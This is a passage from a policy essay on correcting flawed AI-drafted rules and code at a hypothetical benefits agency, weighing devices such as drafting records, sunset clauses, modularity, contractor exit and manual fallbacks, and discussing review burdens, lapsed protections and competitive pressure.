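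Once the agency finds a fault, it needs to know where else the fault appears. In December 2021, programmers discovered a serious weakness in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, and many organizations didn't know which of their systems used it. Governments similarly might not know which audit standards were drafted with a language model that tends to leave out underpayments.

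A useful record would list the rules and code that each model drafted, along with the model's version, its instructions, its first draft and the name of the person who approved the result. It would also state each rule's purpose in one sentence, so that auditors could compare that purpose with what the rule rewards. If "pay each person the correct amount" were written above a standard based only on recoveries, a lawyer might notice the mismatch before she signed.

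Records are useful only if somebody can keep up with them. In 2026, Ascher proposed that agencies generate no more text than their staff can properly evaluate, which would help with rules. Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits the same year, in which people must explain their work without AI. These would help with code.

### The devices at the benefits agency

| Device | What the agency does | Condition it weakens | How it could fail |
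|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Lets the audit standard expire after five years unless parliament renews it | People do not act early, and nobody changes the rule for a very long time | Parliament renews it unread |
| Modularity | Keeps the scoring rule apart from the definition of income | Other things come to depend on the rule | Towns depend on the money |
| Exit | Can move its software to another contractor | Nobody changes the rule, because one company controls the repair | The new contractor keeps the objective |
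| Manual fallback | Has people decide 2 percent of claims without the software | People miss the fault, and nobody dares to switch the software off | A budget cut ends the practice |
| Drafting records | States each rule's purpose and keeps the model's draft | The rule serves a flawed objective, and people miss it | Nobody reads the records |

None of these devices stops AI from shaping the rules, so they don't affect the first condition. They can still be useful without eliminating the others. In the earlier illustration, each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance of holding if the previous ones did, which made the overall chance about 17 percent. If the devices lowered the chance for each of the last three to 50 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 6 percent.

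### Routine renewals, lost protections and competition

Lawmakers have time for only so many sunset reviews. Texas reviews about 22 agencies every two years. A government with 3,000 AI-drafted rules that each expired after five years would have to review 600 a year, so it would be tempted to let AI write the reviews. A model that judged the benefits agency by the agency's own figures would report that recoveries were up and recommend renewal. The government could limit sunsets to the parts of rules that define success, such as audit standards and performance targets, and require reviewers to use the claims that people had decided by hand.

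Expiry dates also end good laws. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse. If claimants' right to appeal a false debt had to be renewed every five years, one chamber of the legislature could abolish it by doing nothing. A government could set expiry dates only for laws that give it powers and exempt those that protect people, but parties would disagree about which laws belong in each group.

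Sunset clauses may not be politically neutral. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, asked 1,639 American adults about proposed laws with and without expiry dates. The dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators may behave differently, but if they respond as the participants did, frequent use of sunsets would favor conservative laws.

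Competition is a harder problem, and Collingridge counted it among the obstacles to correcting a technology. A contractor whose bid includes trained staff, spare capacity and replaceable modules will probably lose to a cheaper one that leaves them out. Regulators dealt with a similar problem in banking by making all banks hold capital against losses, so that caution would be less of a disadvantage. A ministry can likewise require a working fallback in every bid. But no authority can impose such a requirement on rival states that are automating their armies or industries.

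A benefits agency has no such rivals, but a minister who needs to cut its budget could stop having caseworkers decide the 2,000 claims by hand, and the agency would still pay most people on time.
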